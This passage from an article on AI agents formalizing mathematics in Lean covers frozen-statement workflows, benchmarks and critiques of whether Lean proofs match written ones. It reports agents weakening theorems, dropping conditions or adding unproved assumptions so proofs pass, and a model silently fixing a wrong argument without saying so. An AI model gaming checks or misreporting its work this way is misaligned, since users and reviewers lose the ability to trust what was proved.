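In that case the error at least made a proof fail. A definition that is too loose can make later theorems easier to prove, so no failed proof exposes the error. Feng, Pu and colleagues also saw agents work around a wrong statement instead of correcting it, and the researchers then had to undo everything built on it. The experts spent about six person-months on the book and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which newer models have since overtaken.

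### A map, frozen statements and many cheap agents

By the autumn of 2026, some mathematicians described the work as routine. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists several projects from two or three weeks of work with collaborators. One is the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits where solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become singular. It took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines of Lean. A 145-page research paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. The procedure has four steps:

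1. One agent reads several published proofs and picks the most convenient one for formalization. Another agent audits the choice, and a third writes a detailed outline, called a blueprint.
2. An orchestrating agent, which assigns work to the others, draws up a *dependency graph*. Its points are the statements, and its arrows show which statements each proof uses.
3. Agents write the main theorems and the key lemmas in Lean before anyone proves them. These statements are then *frozen*, meaning that no agent may change them.
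4. Up to 12 agents write proofs in parallel. Most of them run on cheap models. Armstrong estimates that the cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, gets about 80% of its work right. Stronger models audit the code and repair the rest.

Freezing the statements lets an agent use a lemma before another agent has proved it. It also keeps agents from weakening a theorem to finish the proof. That is the easiest way to finish a hard proof, and it resembles what happens in repair loops, where a model drops a condition to make an error message disappear. But freezing also preserves any mistakes in the statements, so somebody has to check them before the proofs begin.

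Bai and colleagues allowed one exception to the freeze. An agent that failed repeatedly and found that an assumption was missing could add it to the statement. This is reasonable when the paper makes the assumption elsewhere. In one unacceptable case, though, the added assumptions were key facts that the proof should have derived.

All 20 of their projects compiled with no placeholders. Four experts, two to a paper, then compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 faithful. The article reports this as 473 of 494, or 95.7%, but 494 is the number of Lean files, and its figures for the individual papers add up to 497 statements, of which 24 are unfaithful. Thirteen papers had no unfaithful statements, while one had 6 out of 24. The work used about 110 million tokens per paper, not counting a final stage that shortened the proofs.

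In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer prompts that they say work for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond itself and Mathlib. The special workflows they had to design in February and March 2026 were largely unnecessary by November. Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that more than a dozen people in one research community have verified their papers this way. These accounts show what is possible, but they describe successful projects by people who know the mathematics well, so they don't show how often a newcomer would succeed.

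### Reading the final statement

Nobody needs to read 414,000 lines to know what they prove. The reader needs the final theorem and the definitions it uses. Liehr and colleagues begin with the inequality between two kinds of average:

```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by sorry
```

The brackets introduce two real numbers and the assumptions that neither is negative. A reader compares each assumption with the text, looks for missing or extra ones, and checks how each symbol is defined for unusual inputs. For example, Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0. That convention doesn't affect this statement because the assumptions keep the product from being negative. The assumptions are also necessary, since a = b = −1 would give 1 ≤ −1.

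If the theorem uses a definition from the project, the reader has to read that definition, then any project definitions inside it, and so on until only Mathlib's remain. Arnal and colleagues measured how much reading this takes for the 281 AutoformBench tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved. The median target statement depended on five project definitions or other declarations, totaling 22 lines, and the largest depended on 54 declarations. A reader can skip lemmas that serve only the proof, because the kernel has checked them.

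Software can do part of the job. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes an assumption that an agent has improperly added as an axiom. Comparator, a tool Arnal and colleagues use for grading, checks that the finished theorem exactly matches the frozen one and that its definitions are unchanged. Some interfaces show the paper and the Lean code side by side. In *CausalSmith* (2026), a reader can click a statement to see its Lean assumptions and conclusion, with a label on any assumption the paper does not state.

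Learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write it. About ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check the formal versions of papers from Taylor's own research. Liehr and colleagues trained their group with a game in which a language model writes two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error that the players try to find. Even so, expert reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted a few drafts that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

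### Asking the author

Some statements in papers are ambiguous even to a careful reader. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for authors who want to verify their own papers. One agent splits the paper into a dependency graph, and another examines each statement before translation begins. If the context settles the meaning of an ambiguous statement, the agent writes down the intended reading as an explicit assumption, which the author can change. Otherwise, the agent stops and asks the author. The author also decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result.

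The system's creators ran it on one of their own papers, about the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions. It made 94 interpretations of the text explicit and found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. One proposition was that the effect equals the product of two limits, but the agent constructed an example that satisfies the paper's assumptions, in which the product is 3/2 and the effect is 3/4. The proof had relied on an assumption that the paper never made. The creators kept the formula, added the missing conditions, and obtained Lean proofs of all seven revised results. In a second paper, all twelve results held as printed. In a third, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that it could not repair.

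Without access to the author, an automatic translator would have had to either translate the false proposition faithfully or replace it with a true one.

### Two measurements

*AIProver* (October 2026) tests theorems together with their proofs, but not whole papers. The test set of its benchmark, LoCoBench, has 771 items, 700 from the library of the proof assistant Mizar and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. None of the items had a public Lean version.

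The system combines an open model with 119 billion parameters and a *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and controls what happens after each step. A coding agent rewrote the harness, keeping a record of the versions that failed. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning inside the best version. The rewards favoured capturing the right meaning over finishing the proof, with 0.50 for a correct theorem with an unfinished proof and 0.30 for a complete proof of a theorem that did not match the reference.

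A general coding agent can also plan the work and have AIProver write the Lean. The table gives the share of items for which at least one of four attempts had a complete proof and a statement judged faithful. The share that compiled is in brackets.

| Helper | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% (92.2%) | 34.1% (97.0%) |
| OpenGauss | 54.3% (99.0%) | 41.9% (98.8%) |
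| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5% (100%) | 44.5% (100%) |
| AIProver | 79.8% (100%) | 62.4% (98.7%) |

Without a helper, both agents wrote Lean that compiled for more than 90% of items, but more than half of those items still failed. AIProver nearly doubled both agents' scores, but an existing helper had already brought Claude Code to 72.5%. AIProver's gain beyond that came from algebra and number theory. On logic and related fields, which supply 471 of the items, AIProver scored 70.7% and Numina-Lean-Agent 70.1%. AIProver was also cheaper, at $1.55 per attempt against $2.03.

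Language models decided which statements were faithful. For each Mizar item, two models each compared the Lean with the original Mizar text, and a back-translation of the Lean with the English. All four comparisons had to succeed. This test is strict, but counting the best of four attempts is generous. A language model wrote the English for the Mizar items, so it may be more regular than the text of a real paper.

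Human experts wrote and reviewed the statements of AutoformBench's 341 tasks, so the benchmark does not test the step where errors in meaning are most likely. The agent has to supply the proof and any missing theory. Astra introduced new definitions in 73.3% of its 281 solutions, and 94% of its proof code was in supporting lemmas and definitions. Astra's high score is evidence that agents can build the theory around a correct statement, but not that they can write the statement. Wang and colleagues found research statements more error-prone than their proofs.

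### When the Lean proof is a different proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside a written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) objects to treating the Lean proof as a check of the written one.

They begin with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the claim is true. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that relies on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a proof that compiles. The user would learn that the claim is true, but not that the argument was wrong.

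Formalization can also change a correct argument. To show that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A, their written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of all entries of A.

Their main example from OpenAI's work is an estimate for reversing a certain derivative on a two-dimensional torus. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, and the Lean code uses m + 5. The difference comes from a sum over pairs of whole numbers k, the frequencies of the function:

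- If r derivatives of the input are bounded, its component at frequency k shrinks like (1 + |k|)^(−r).
- Reversing the derivative costs one factor of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the output costs m more.
- The terms therefore shrink like (1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − r). In two dimensions, their sum is finite if the exponent is below −2.

With r = m + 4 the exponent is −3, and with r = m + 5 it is −4. Both sums are finite, but the Lean estimate requires a stronger assumption on the input, so it is a weaker result. In a second example, a bound on the pressure, the Lean statement contains a quantity that the written one does not. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact.

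Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code does not follow OpenAI's written proof. They state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

### Their theorem about ambiguity

They also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose that a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists and meaningless if it does not. For the equation x + y − n = 0, there is always a solution, x = n and y = 0, so no such n exists. Yet this simplified form of their Lean example compiles:

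```
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets n₀ to 0 and r to 1, and the proved statement is about a number the textbook never defined.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can decide in every case whether n exists. This holds even for a program with an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The question becomes harder without limit as the chains of "for all" and "there is" in the definition get longer. They conclude that no translator can always return either a faithful version or the verdict "this cannot be translated".

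The theorem is sound, but it applies to a translator that must always answer correctly. It does not rule out one that sometimes reports that it cannot decide, or that asks the author. A translator could also state the existence of n as an explicit assumption, so that the reader can see what the remark depends on. Human translators have no general method for such questions either, and the theorem does not show how often they arise in real papers.

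Evidence from practice is more troubling. In the spring of 2026, researchers at Meta announced Lean versions of 26 textbooks, about 500,000 lines in all. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the Lean matched the textbooks' meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. In a book where 56% of the target statements had reportedly been formalized, one user could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. The Meta researchers later created AutoformBench, which uses statements written by human experts.

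### What a checked proof still establishes

Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the general answer to the objection, which is that a checked proof establishes the formal statement whichever route the proof takes. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. A person who wants to know whether solutions can blow up therefore has to read the final Lean theorem and its definitions of a solution, smoothness and blow-up, but doesn't need to check the number of derivatives in an intermediate estimate. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the same point about Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof, and adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

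Departures from the written proof are often deliberate. Lee describes a project on sphere packing that replaced a technical part of the published argument with a more direct one, because the original would have taken too long to formalize. Agents can also do nearly as well without the written proof. Arnal and colleagues tested models on 341 tasks with and without the textbook. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with it and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without it.

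That result also supports the objection, because if agents do nearly as well without the written proof, their success is little evidence that the proof is right. Lee suggests that authors who doubt an argument can formalize it and see whether it breaks, but the cubic shows that an agent may instead repair the argument without saying so. Anyone who wants to use OpenAI's four-derivative estimate in another paper also has to check its written proof, because the Lean code gives no support for that use. There is no reliable automatic test of whether a Lean proof follows a written one, so *AIProver* doesn't score that property.

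A project can narrow the gap by freezing each lemma exactly as the paper states it. An agent must then prove that version or report that it failed, so only the steps inside each lemma's proof can still differ from the paper's. Someone then has to compare every lemma with the paper, as Bai and colleagues' experts did, not only the final theorem.
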